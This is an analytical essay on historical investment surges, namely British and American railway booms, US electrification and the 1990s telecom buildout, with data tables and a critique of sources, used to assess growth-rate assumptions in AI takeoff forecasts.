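**Railroads.** Tunguz credits the 6% to Ulmer, by way of an investment firm's website. Ulmer's table gives spending in dollars, $380 million in 1870 and $420 million in 1871, so spending peaked a year later than Tunguz says. Converting those dollars to a share of GDP requires a GDP estimate from another source. The Advisor Perspectives column used one such estimate and got nearly 6% at the start of the 1870s, but an average of 2.4% for the 1870s and 1880s. Ulmer's data therefore support both the investors' 6% and a figure close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.24%. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), who wrote a book about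 the 1870s boom, puts railroad spending at 2–3% of GDP.

The single-year peak is the less reliable number. For the years before 1912, Ulmer had samples of railroad accounts for about every third year and filled the gaps using miles of track. To test the method, Ulmer applied it to 1912–28, for which actual figures existed. The estimates were off by 12% on average and by 46% in the worst year, and they moved in the wrong direction in seven years out of sixteen. Ulmer thought the method worked better for the earlier period, when laying track made up more of the spending, but warned that the estimated year-to-year changes before 1910 were rough.

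*Trends and Cycles in Capital Formation by United States Railroads* (Ulmer, 1954) bases its own analysis on moving averages. Its five-year average centred on 1872 is $318 million, a quarter below the 1871 peak. If $420 million was 6% of GDP, $318 million was about 4.5%. Both figures leave out land. Van Nieuwerburgh's average may also be too low, because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

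GDP is uncertain too. Williamson points out in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* that nobody collected or even defined it before the 1930s. Estimates for the nineteenth century therefore use records that people kept for other purposes, and are generally less accurate the further back they go. If the economy of 1871 was 20% larger than the estimate, the railroad peak was 5% of GDP, not 6%. Such an error affects the base and the peak share, but not the growth rate of spending, which doesn't involve GDP.

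Tunguz appears to have calculated the 0.9% figure for the Manhattan Project by dividing the cost of the whole project by a single year's GDP. The table lists spending of $36 billion in 2025 dollars, which is $2 billion in wartime dollars at the rate Tunguz used for the Second World War, about 18 to 1. Two of Tunguz's sources, Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), put the total through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. American GDP in 1945 was $228 billion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series, and $2 billion is 0.9% of that.

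The Congressional Research Service figure of 0.4% covers only the peak year, so it is the right one for the record sheet. The date of that peak is less certain, because the Congressional Research Service puts it in 1946 and Brookings in 1944, although both cite the same official history. With a start in 1942, the duration from start to peak is either four years or two. Wellerstein's breakdown puts 73% of the cost under plant and 27% under operations, so not all the money was investment.

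The choice between measuring annual and total spending matters for Cotra's spending cap, which started from 0.75% of GDP a year for four years, or 3% of one year's GDP in total. The Manhattan Project cost a total of $2.2 billion, including 1946, or about 1% of one year's GDP.

Estimates of Apollo's share of GDP probably differ because Tunguz's 0.7% covers all of NASA, while the 0.4% figure covers only Apollo. In fiscal 1966, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, the whole agency received about 0.6%, which is close to Tunguz's number. Estimates of the program's total cost also vary, from $19.4 billion to $25.4 billion, probably because some include related missions such as the Skylab space station.

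**Telecoms.** Tunguz's peak of 1.2% of GDP and the 1.10% average for 1996 to 2003 can't come from the same series. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that listed American telecom companies invested $121 billion in 2000, which matches Tunguz's figure, and only $49 billion in 2002, less than 0.5% of GDP. With a year that low, spending that peaked at 1.2% could hardly have averaged 1.10%. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gave an average of 0.8% for the same years, which fits those companies' spending better. EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged assembling the historical figures on different bases.

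Even the arithmetic in such tables needs checking. Tunguz puts Second World War spending at 37.8% of GDP, but the notes derive this by dividing $63 billion by $175 billion, which gives 36%. One of the cited sources, the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), puts defence spending at more than 40% of GDP in both 1943 and 1944. The wartime figure also covers all military spending, while the railroad figure beside it covers only construction. Marciniak warns that mixing categories such as corporate investment and public research budgets can make AI look more exceptional than it is.

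### Why a high peak share says little about growth

A takeoff model needs a growth rate, and even a correct ranking of surges by peak share would not provide one, because spending can reach the same peak slowly from a large base or quickly from almost nothing. Spending that goes from 3% to 6% of GDP in five years has to grow about 14 percentage points a year faster than the economy, using continuously compounded rates. Spending that goes from 0.05% to 0.4% in three years has to grow about 69 points a year faster, though its peak share is one-fifteenth as large.

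Railroad spending grew by only 11% in 1871, the year it peaked. Most of the growth leading to that peak came before 1870, when Ulmer's series begins, so the largest private surge in Tunguz's table has no usable growth rate. The series covers all of the next railroad boom, which reached a lower share of GDP. Spending rose from $125 million in 1879 to $440 million in 1881, an increase too large for gaps in the records to explain.

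## Railways in Britain and the United States

During the Railway Mania, spending on British railways rose almost ninefold, from £5 million a year in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, and then fell by 70% in three years. The episode is useful for studying how fast a surge grows because it has a usable yearly record. It also came only a few years after a smaller railway boom, so it bears on whether one technology can have more than one surge. The United States had two railroad booms after the Civil War, one ending in 1873 and one in the early 1880s, but their yearly records are much rougher.

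### How Britain authorised and paid for a railway

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament, mainly because only Parliament could force landowners to sell the land along the route. Promoters advertised for subscribers, drew up detailed plans and submitted them by the end of November for the next year's session. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that promoters also had to submit a contract in which named subscribers, who had paid a 10% deposit, committed to provide three quarters of the capital. Parliamentary committees then heard the promoters and their opponents.

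In return for the deposit, a subscriber received scrip, a certificate that became shares if the Act passed. The company then demanded the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives the typical deposit as £1 on a £20 share, or 5%, half of Campbell and Turner's figure. Either way, subscribers still owed at least nine tenths of the price after deciding to invest. Many sold their scrip but remained liable for the calls.

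Railway spending therefore came years after investors' enthusiasm. Odlyzko estimates that construction usually began about a year after the Act and took several more years. Railway shares peaked in August 1845, Parliament authorised the most mileage in 1846, and spending peaked in 1847. Companies spent £158 million from 1845 to 1850, more than 90% of it after 1845.

Shareholders kept paying partly because they had to and partly because, in Odlyzko's account, they preferred finishing the lines for a small return to abandoning them for none. Some could barely pay. William Chaplin, chairman and largest shareholder of the London and South Western Railway, had difficulty paying the calls on its new shares.

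A forecaster who took falling share prices as the end of the investment surge would have been two years early. Parliament's authorisations of new lines were a better guide to the timing but overstated how much would be built. Parliament approved about 9,400 miles of line between 1844 and 1847, while the network grew by only about 4,500 miles between 1844 and 1850.

### Spending in the 1840s, year by year

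Odlyzko took yearly figures for railway investment, GDP and mileage from B. R. Mitchell's historical statistics. The growth rates, shares and miles opened below are calculated from these figures.

| Year | Spending (£ million) | Growth | Share of GDP | Miles opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | −11% | 1.0% | 105 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 4% | 1.0% | 104 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 162% | 2.4% | 293 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 129% | 5.2% | 595 |
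| 1847 | 43.9 | 46% | 7.3% | 909 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | −25% | 5.7% | 1,400 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | −25% | 4.2% | 687 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | −47% | 2.5% | 589 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | −24% | 1.8% | 269 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | −2% | 1.7% | 446 |

The surge lasts only two years if the growth threshold sets its start, in 1845, and three if it is dated from the first wave of finance, in the parliamentary session of 1844. Spending grew by a factor of 8.78 between 1844 and 1847, which is a sustained growth rate of 106% a year, or 72% as an instantaneous rate. At the 22% instantaneous rate that Davidson used for chip output, the same increase would take ten years.

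Higher prices explain little of this growth. Wholesale prices rose about 20% over the three years, and adjusting for that lowers the sustained rate to 94%. The number of miles opened each year also rose about ninefold between 1844 and 1847. Payments and openings happened at different times, but the similar increases do mean that the money was spent on building track.

At least until 1847, other British investment grew alongside railway investment, even though some contemporaries had warned that railway spending on the scale promoters wanted would endanger the rest of the economy. Investment outside railways rose from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, while railways went from a sixth of all investment to half. Total investment rose from 6% of GDP to nearly 15%.

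In Mitchell's data, railway investment from 1841 to 1850 adds up to about a third of an average year's GDP, a little less than the 40% in Aschenbrenner's comparison. Mitchell's total averages just over 3% of GDP a year, but the yearly share was about 1% in 1844 and above 5% in only three years.

### The 1830s boom, and what counted as recognition

Steam railways had been running for twenty years when the surge of the 1840s began. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 and showed that locomotives could haul coal, but it was paying dividends of only 5% at the end of the decade, and few investors rushed to copy it. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in September 1830, changed their minds. Its promoters had expected most of their revenue to come from freight, and an early prospectus included no revenue from passengers. The railway carried far more passengers than the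 stagecoaches ever had.

In October 1830, the promoters of a planned railway between Edinburgh and Glasgow expected £17,600 a year from passengers. In December, when the first revenue figures from the new Liverpool and Manchester line had probably come out, they expected £48,000. Odlyzko attributes most of the increase to the Liverpool and Manchester's success.

Investors recognised the potential of railways when they saw the revenue of one working line, but the large commitments took another five years. Parliament authorised 201 miles of railway in 1835, 956 in 1836 and 544 in 1837, when a financial panic ended the boom in shares. Spending kept rising for two more years and peaked at £11 million in 1839.

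By the early 1840s investors had better evidence from the profits of the main lines built during the 1830s boom. A few railways were earning about 10% when government bonds paid around 3%. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the 1830s boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Those profits, together with good harvests, set off the much larger boom that followed.

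| Entry | 1830s boom | 1840s boom |
|---|---|---|
| Start year and rule | 1832, threshold | 1845, threshold |
| Base | £0.3 million, 0.07% of GDP | £5.0 million, 1.0% of GDP |
| Peak growth rate | 106% | 162% |
| Sustained growth rate | 88% | 106% |
| Duration | 7 years | 2 years |
| Peak share | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Fall after the peak | 51% | 70% |

The threshold works badly for the 1830s because spending began close to zero. A rise from £0.4 million to £0.8 million in 1833 counts as 100% growth, though the extra money would have built only a few miles of line. Dating the surge from the wave of authorisations in 1836 instead gives a base of 0.3% of GDP and a duration of three years. The sustained growth rate stays at 88% because it is measured from 1836 to 1838 in either case.

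These were probably two separate railway surges rather than one. Spending fell every year from 1840 to 1843, by 56% in all, and Parliament authorised only 49 miles of railway in 1838 and 91 in 1843. Investors had stopped, then started again when they had new evidence. Spending in the second boom's peak year was also four times that in the first's.

Still, the combined period is useful because many takeoff models hold one growth rate for a decade or longer. Spending grew by an average of 37% a year from 1831 to 1847, including the slump, and by 19% a year from the 1839 peak to the 1847 peak. For a ten-year forecast, figures like these are a better guide than the 106% rate that lasted three years.

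A third boom followed in the 1860s. In *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, Odlyzko (2024) estimates that real investment was about as large as in the 1840s boom, though smaller relative to the economy. The network grew from about 10,000 miles to 15,000. Financiers hid much of the borrowing from investors, and official statistics miss some of it, so there is no reliable yearly series for a record sheet. Even so, three surges in three decades are hard to fit into a model with one wake-up. Odlyzko similarly criticizes standard models of how technologies spread for failing to reproduce these bursts of construction.

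### Whether the investors were wrong

Odlyzko thinks investors in the 1840s were badly mistaken, and calls the Mania a "collective hallucination". If he is right, their spending may be a poor guide to what better-informed investors would do.

*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) compares the promised and actual costs and revenues of new lines. The promised cost was about £20,000 a mile, and the promised revenue was £2,000 a mile each year. The lines typically cost 50% to 100% more than promised and earned only about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Investors had expected yearly revenue equal to 10% of their investment, but they got between 2.5% and 5%, before paying for staff and fuel.

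Odlyzko argues that they could have seen this coming, because the country did not have enough traffic. A rough calculation supports the argument. At £2,000 of revenue a mile, the lines authorised between 1844 and 1847 would have needed to earn about £19 million a year, three times what the whole industry earned in 1845. Total railway revenue did not reach about £25 million, the sum of those two amounts, until 1860.

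Two beliefs helped investors overlook the problem. Many thought that railways always attracted more traffic than forecast, as the Liverpool and Manchester had. But forecasters had learned from that line, and some later estimates were very accurate. In 1838 the promoters of the Edinburgh and Glasgow expected £82,600 a year from passengers, and the line took £82,300 in 1844–45. Investors also expected branch lines to feed long-distance passengers into the main lines, but the average train journey was only 15 miles.

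The economists Gareth Campbell and John Turner have defended the investors, partly on the basis of who they were. They found from Parliament's lists of subscribers that women and clergymen, stereotyped as naive investors, had put up just 1.2% of the capital, while merchants had put up 31%. About 3,200 people who subscribed both early in the boom and near its peak together provided 47%. Railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors, which makes it harder to see the Mania as a scheme to fleece outsiders.

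These lists are incomplete. The second covers only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it leaves out small investors near the peak, and subscribers could sell their scrip to people who appear on neither list. Even a complete list would show only that investors had business experience, and experienced merchants can also overestimate railway traffic.

Share prices provide a more direct test. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, found that investors predicted short-term changes in dividends well but long-term changes badly. Once short-term growth was taken into account, railway shares were not overpriced compared with other shares. In this view, investors were rational but short-sighted. Another explanation is that a new technology becomes riskier for the whole economy as its wide adoption becomes more likely, so share prices can rise and fall without anyone making a mistake.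 Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little evidence for this.

The two sides disagree more about whether to call the investors irrational than about the facts. Campbell's result is about how shares were priced given the dividends investors expected soon, while Odlyzko's is about the revenue of lines that would not open for years. In both accounts, investors made poor long-term forecasts, and the decision to build a railway should depend on long-term forecasts.

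The British railway boom of the 1830s paid off, and its sustained growth rate of 88% was not far below the 106% of the boom that disappointed. The booms differed more in size, with spending peaking at 2% of GDP in the first and 7.3% in the second. Two cases are suggestive at best, but mistaken expectations seem to have raised the amount spent more than the speed at which spending rose. The British figures are therefore safer evidence for a growth rate than for a ceiling on spending.

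### What ended the British surge, and what it left

New railway projects declined before construction did. As railway shares fell and a financial panic hit in 1847, fewer promoters could raise money, and the mileage Parliament authorised dropped from 4,538 in 1846 to 1,354 in 1847 and 8 in 1850. Companies finished much of what they had already started but built little after that.

Disappointing returns reinforced the decline. Revenue per mile fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to £1,830 in 1848, as companies opened lines in places with less traffic. For a while this did not show in their accounts. Odlyzko gives the example of a railway that had 100 miles in service and was building 200 more. It could count the revenue of every section as it opened but pay dividends only on the capital of completed branches, so its dividends made the investment look more profitable than it was. Such practices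 probably helped companies keep raising money. Odlyzko does not think outright fraud caused the losses, even though George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, stole from shareholders.

By April 1850 the share index was 66% below its 1845 peak. Dividends on ordinary shares averaged 1.83% that year. *The Economist* later judged that the railways were a credit to the country's engineering but that "commercially, they are great failures".

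Britain kept the railway lines built during the surge. Its network tripled from about 2,100 miles in 1844 to 6,600 in 1850, and the industry's revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850 and again by 1860. Even in 1852, spending was nearly twice its pre-surge level.

### The American booms

British railways raised money almost entirely from private investors, and Parliament limited how much they could borrow. American railroads also had help from governments. Congress gave some of them alternate square-mile blocks of public land along their routes, which they could sell to settlers or use as security for bonds. This suited railroads crossing empty country, where there couldn't be much traffic until the line was built.

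An American railroad owed interest on its bonds whatever it earned, while a British company could cut its dividend if its lines earned less than expected. Odlyzko notes that American railroads had much more debt and less share capital, and that large parts of the industry went bankrupt several times during the nineteenth century. In Britain, railway bankruptcies were almost unheard of until 1866.

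A financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell American railroad bonds, and buyers would not take all the bonds on offer. In September 1873, Jay Cooke's bank, which had been selling bonds for the land-grant Northern Pacific Railway, failed. More than a hundred railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to Tiarsmith (2026) in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

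Ulmer's yearly figures give these entries:

| Entry | Boom ending in 1873 | Boom of the early 1880s |
|---|---|---|
| Start year and rule | Before 1870 | 1880, threshold |
| Base | Unknown | $125 million, just over 1% of GDP |
| Peak growth rate | Unknown | 126% |
| Sustained growth rate | Unknown | 47% |
| Duration | Unknown (spending peaked in 1871) | 1 year |
| Peak share | 5–6%, disputed | About 4% |
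| Fall after the peak | 65% | 55% |

The GDP shares for the 1880s are rough estimates. Railroad spending averaged $243 million a year over the 1870s and 1880s, which the Advisor Perspectives column put at 2.4% of GDP. That implies an average GDP of about $10 billion. Using this average for 1881, which falls near the middle of the period, puts that year's spending of $440 million at about 4% of GDP.

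**The boom ending in 1873.** Spending seems to have been falling for two years before Cooke's bank failed. It fell 10% in 1872, 31% in 1873 and 44% in 1874. The evidence for the early part of that decline depends heavily on one set of accounts, for the year to June 1873, because Ulmer had to estimate the years before it. Track construction also slowed before the crash. Railroads added about 8,100 miles in the year to June 1871, slightly fewer the next year and 6,000 the year after that. So the crash probably deepened the slump rather than starting it.

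The boom of the early 1880s had only two years of growth before its peak, so the three-year window for the sustained rate has to include 1882, when spending had already started to fall. In the company accounts Ulmer had for the years to June 1880 and June 1882, spending grew 75% a year. Miles of track added each year grew by about 50% a year from 1879 to 1882. The five-year averages in Ulmer (1954), in *The Nature and Limitations of the Data*, rise by 34% a year at their fastest and take four years to peak after crossing the threshold. Averaging flattens any short boom, so 34% is probably too low. A range of 35% to 50% seems fair for the sustained rate, and the duration could be from one to four years.

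The 1880s boom may not have been a separate surge. Ulmer (1954), in *Long Cycles*, found that railroad investment moved in waves lasting between 10 and 23 years, but counted the 1880s wave only tentatively because the slump that followed was shallower than the others. That slump coincided with a severe depression that reached its lowest point in 1885.

Britain's sustained growth rate in railway spending in the 1840s was at least twice the American rate of the 1880s, although both surges started from about 1% of GDP. The American boom was also largely a recovery. Spending in 1881 was only 5% above its 1871 peak, or about 20% above it after adjusting for cheaper construction. British companies passed their 1839 peak in the first year of their surge and went on to spend four times that peak. The British case is therefore more informative for forecasting how fast an industry can grow beyond its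 previous peak. It may also overstate how fast other industries can grow, since labourers did most of the work by hand and companies could expand by hiring more of them.

The American lines stayed in use too. Ulmer considered abandoned track negligible before 1910. In the 1870s, railroads retired about $5 million of property a year, out of a stock worth more than $8 billion, both at 1929 prices. The bankruptcies changed who owned the railroads, but the trains kept running, and the network grew from about 82,000 miles of track in 1873 to 200,000 in 1890.

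## Electrification

Capital spending by American electric utilities peaked in 1924, 42 years after Edison's Pearl Street power station opened, and did not exceed that level until 1947. Every railway boom with a usable record peaked within seven years of its start. Electrification is the slow case among the precedents, and it fits poorly with any model in which fast spending begins soon after people recognize what a technology can do.

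### Four decades of utility spending

Ulmer, whose estimates also supplied the American railroad figures, produced a yearly series of private utilities' capital spending from 1881 to 1950. It leaves out land and publicly owned plants. There were no direct spending figures before 1921, so Ulmer worked backwards from what censuses and a government survey recorded about the value of the utilities' plant. The five-year averages are the most reliable part of the series for those years:

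| Period | Average spending per year ($ million) | Yearly growth since previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1885–89 | 7 | – |
| 1890–94 | 18 | 20% |
| 1895–99 | 34 | 14% |
| 1900–04 | 75 | 17% |
| 1905–09 | 135 | 12% |
| 1910–14 | 197 | 8% |
| 1915–19 | 164 | −4% |
| 1920–24 | 487 | 24% |
| 1925–29 | 688 | 7% |
| 1930–34 | 348 | −13% |

The early yearly figures are less reliable. For 1902 to 1912, Ulmer assumed that generating capacity grew along a smooth curve, so the steady rise in those years partly reflects that assumption. When Ulmer tried the same methods on 1921–32, for which reported figures existed, the yearly estimates were off by 16% on average and the five-year averages by only 2.2%. Ulmer also used different methods for 1912 and 1913, which may account for much of the apparent 43% drop in spending in 1913.

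The record sheet below covers the whole period up to the Depression and, within it, the decade from 1915 to 1925, when spending grew faster than in any other decade that began after it had passed $100 million a year. That threshold excludes the 1880s, when spending grew faster but from almost nothing. The sheet also leaves out the separate rise in spending after the Second World War.

| Entry | Whole period | Fastest decade |
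|---|---|---|
| Start year and rule | 1884, threshold | 1916, threshold |
| Base | $1 million, about 0.01% of GDP | $124 million, 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Peak growth rate | 103% (1920) | 103% (1920) |
| Sustained growth rate | 66% (1883–86) | 43% (1921–24) |
| Duration | 40 years | 8 years |
| Peak share | About 0.9% | About 0.9% |
| Fall after the peak | 15% | 15% |

The later GDP shares are rough. Ulmer gives spending in 1929 dollars, while Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives output in 1972 dollars. The shares come from converting both to 1945 prices, using Ulmer's construction cost index and that year's GDP of $228 billion.

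The 66% rate is no use to a forecaster because it describes a rise from only $1 million to $4 million a year. At the average cost in New York State, $4 million paid for about twenty early power stations. Spending grew by an average of 18% a year over the 41 years from base to peak, or 16% as an instantaneous rate. It grew 11% a year from 1904 to 1924.

The 43% rate is within the range of 35% to 50% for the American railroad boom of the 1880s. Inflation does not explain it, because construction costs barely changed between 1921 and 1924. But growth this fast lasted only three years and was partly a recovery from the First World War. Adjusted for construction costs, spending in 1924 was about 65% higher than in 1912. It then stayed between $650 million and $770 million a year until 1930, and the Depression cut it by 83% in the next three years.

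### Why factories took so long

Devine explains why factories, potentially among the largest users of electricity, were slow to benefit from it. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

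The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one motor could drive more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically saved 20–25% of the coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest saving would have cut total costs by less than 1%.

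The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and have a lighter roof. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But an owner had to reorganise the factory to get the full benefit, and often had to buy five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. Each motor had to cover its own machine's maximum load, whereas a motor under group drive only had to cover its group's average load, because the machines rarely all needed full power at once.

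David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric power in factories before the 1920s largely to the fact that existing steam-powered factories still worked. Their owners had already paid for them, so a new factory had to save enough to cover its entire cost. Replacing a serviceable plant was usually unprofitable, even for an owner who expected every future factory to be electric. In the 1920s, good conditions for investment led companies to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive, with a separate electric motor for each machine.

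Productivity followed the same timetable. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright argue that higher wages, as well as electrification, pushed companies to reorganise work. Industrial wages had risen by 50–70% relative to prices since before the war, after mass immigration from Europe ended. Sytsma (2025) retells the factory story as a possible guide to AI in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*. The comparison depends on whether companies need to reorganise work in a similar way before AI raises productivity.

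The table shows the spread of electric motors, using horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* and Devine's totals for all factory machinery.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Electric share of factory power | Share of motor capacity using purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.02 | 0.3% | – |
| 1899 | 0.5 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 25% | 36% |
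| 1919 | 15.6 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 78% | 64% |

These are shares of capacity, so they probably overstate electricity's share of the work done in the later years, when unit drive required more motor capacity for the same job.

### Utilities and their customers

The last column of the table points to a gap in the utility series. Until some time between 1914 and 1919, most of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. Hotels and electric railways commonly built their own power plants too. Ulmer estimated the value of these plants separately, and the yearly changes in value give a rough measure of customers' investment after subtracting wear:

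| Net addition to power plant (millions of 1929 dollars) | Utilities, private and public | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890s | 506 | 408 | 914 |
| 1900s | 1,523 | 1,166 | 2,689 |
| 1910s | 1,308 | −67 | 1,242 |
| 1920s | 4,017 | 702 | 4,719 |

Including customers' investment makes the surge larger, earlier and flatter. It adds 77% to net investment in the 1900s but only 17% in the 1920s. Utilities alone added 2.6 times as much plant in the 1920s as in the 1900s, while utilities and customers together added less than 1.8 times as much. Some of the utilities' growth therefore came from customers who let their own generators wear out and bought power instead. If the 17% also applied to gross spending, combined spending would peak at a little over 1% of GDP.

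The customers' figures are less certain than the utilities'. Ulmer had data on customers' generating capacity only for 1900, 1910, 1920 and from 1940 onward, and filled the gaps by assuming that the ratio of customers' capacity to utilities' capacity changed steadily. For the years before 1900, Ulmer used the 1900 ratio.

The utility spending figures also leave out what customers spent on using the electricity, including motors, wiring and new buildings. No comparable dollar series exists for this spending, but horsepower figures give a rough idea of its timing. Factories added about 0.8 million horsepower of electric motors a year from 1909 to 1914, 1.4 million from 1914 to 1919 and 1.8 million in the 1920s. Annual additions nearly doubled in the same years that the utilities' spending fell, so a forecaster who tracked only the utilities would have missed the acceleration in factory electrification.

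### Recognition without a surge

Many engineers saw what electricity could do for factories long before spending peaked. In 1895 Crocker and two colleagues reported an "extreme view" that every tool should have its own motor. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have it. Group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, but by then few doubted the value of electric motors, and the dispute was over how to use them.

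Spending growth did not speed up after these predictions. The utilities' average spending grew 16% a year between the early 1890s and the early 1900s, and 10% a year over the next ten years. A takeoff model that placed wake-up in 1904 and applied the 22% instantaneous rate that Davidson used for chip output would have forecast a rise in spending from $91 million to $7.4 billion by 1924, more than nine times the actual figure and about 8% of GDP.

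The model can fairly be defended by saying that wake-up refers to the people who control the money, not to engineers, but this makes recognition harder to identify in advance. A factory owner could agree fully with Crocker's summary and still be right to keep the steam engine for another fifteen years. Spending depended on whether electrification paid at a particular factory in a particular year, and the answer changed at different times for different owners. A modeller who defines recognition as the point when owners started to spend cannot then use it to explain why they started.

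The deeper problem is the assumption that supply, not demand, limits growth after wake-up. Demand still limited electrification's growth after 1904, because customers had old equipment to use up and factories to redesign. A takeoff model can allow for this by adding a delay between wake-up and fast growth, or by starting fast growth only when customers can profit from replacing what they have. For electrification, the delay was nearly twenty years, from the predictions of the early 1900s to the fast growth of 1921–24. This figure comes from a single case and depended on how long steam-era factories lasted.

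### Whether finance and local monopolies set the pace

Another explanation is that utilities wanted to build faster but could not raise the money. Before state regulation, most operated under franchises from individual cities. According to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, state regulation began in earnest in about 1907 and had spread to almost every state by around 1920. David and Wright argue that state regulation let utilities largely escape city governments and build regional networks, while holding companies, which each owned many utilities, brought in capital. Electricity became substantially cheaper in real terms after 1914–17, and electrification then accelerated.

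Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, give direct evidence that utilities had difficulty raising money. They found that this difficulty led utility executives to accept state control of their profits in return for a secure local monopoly, which they expected would let them borrow more cheaply. Utility bonds from 1910 to 1919 show that it did, but only slightly. This counts against the idea that weak legal protection had made borrowing very expensive, although bond data can't show how many projects never found a lender. Hausman and Neufeld also found higher output in regulated states. That fits the finance explanation, but states where utilities were already growing may have been quicker to regulate them.

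*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) finds that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. It links the delays in adoption to electricity transmission and financial markets. If electrifying benefited these manufacturers while others went without it, old factories can't be the whole reason for the delay.

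The timing is less helpful for judging the effect of state regulation. Regulation spread while utility spending was slowing and then falling, though World War I also raised construction costs by 81% between 1913 and 1918. Spending jumped in the early 1920s, when nearly all states had regulation, but by then the war was over and construction costs had dropped. Any of these changes could have contributed to the jump.

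The strongest evidence against finance as the main cause is that factories did not have to wait for a utility. In 1909 factories generated the power for nearly two thirds of their electric motor capacity, yet three quarters of factory power was still not electric. Small factories had more reason to wait because small generating plants were inefficient, but a large manufacturer with its own steam engine could add a generator. The country was not short of capital overall either, since investors had put about 4% of GDP into railroads in 1881, more than four times the share that went into utilities at their peak.

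Finance and regulation therefore seem to explain the utilities' jump in the 1920s better than they explain the slow start in factories. This matters for a forecast because more money can shorten a delay caused by finance but does much less when customers are waiting for old equipment to wear out.

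## The telecom and dot-com buildout, 1995–2002

American telecommunications companies raised their yearly capital spending from $55 billion in 1996 to $118 billion in 2000, then cut it to $57 billion by 2003. Factory owners had delayed electrification until their steam engines wore out, but the telecom companies built ahead of demand, for traffic they expected within a few years. They borrowed much of the money, so their boom shows how long lenders will finance growth before the revenue arrives.

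### What companies built, and what set it off

Long-distance fibre-optic cable grew the most. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004), Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counted four companies with nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. US fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. The number of long-distance carriers serving Chicago rose from about five in 1990 to twenty in 2000.

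Local networks multiplied too. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition, and many new companies entered the market hoping to lease lines from the regional "Baby Bell" companies. Others dug up streets to lay their own fibre. A consultant told Charles Gerena of the Richmond Fed that in Washington, each company laid its fibre next to what another had laid the month before, until the mayor suspended the digging. Mobile companies built six nationwide networks using three different technologies, while their subscribers rose from 28 million in 1995 to 97 million in 2000. Internet start-ups, the "dot-coms", bought servers and software to run their websites.

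The Act is a convenient starting date for the boom, which may have begun earlier. Gasman (2005) dates the boom in telecom equipment to the mid-1990s, when lawmakers seemed about to deregulate the industry. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date its start to 1997. Between those dates, web browsers and flat monthly fees turned the internet from a tool for academics into a consumer service, and traffic grew very rapidly for about two years. Many investors came to believe that traffic would keep doubling every 100 days.

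### The yearly record

Spending by publicly traded telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, an average of 21% a year. These often-quoted figures come from Doms, who took them from Compustat, a database of company accounts. They include some of the companies' spending abroad.

For the years in between, the table uses a similar series from USTelecom, the broadband companies' trade association, which Brogan (2019) published in *U.S. Broadband Investment Continued Upswing in 2018*. The series covers fixed-line, mobile and cable companies and is meant to exclude foreign investment. The revenue figures are from Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*.

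| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Growth | Telecom revenue ($ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | – | 212 | 26% |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 18% | 231 | 28% |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 10% | 246 | 29% |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 28% | 269 | 34% |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 29% | 293 | 40% |
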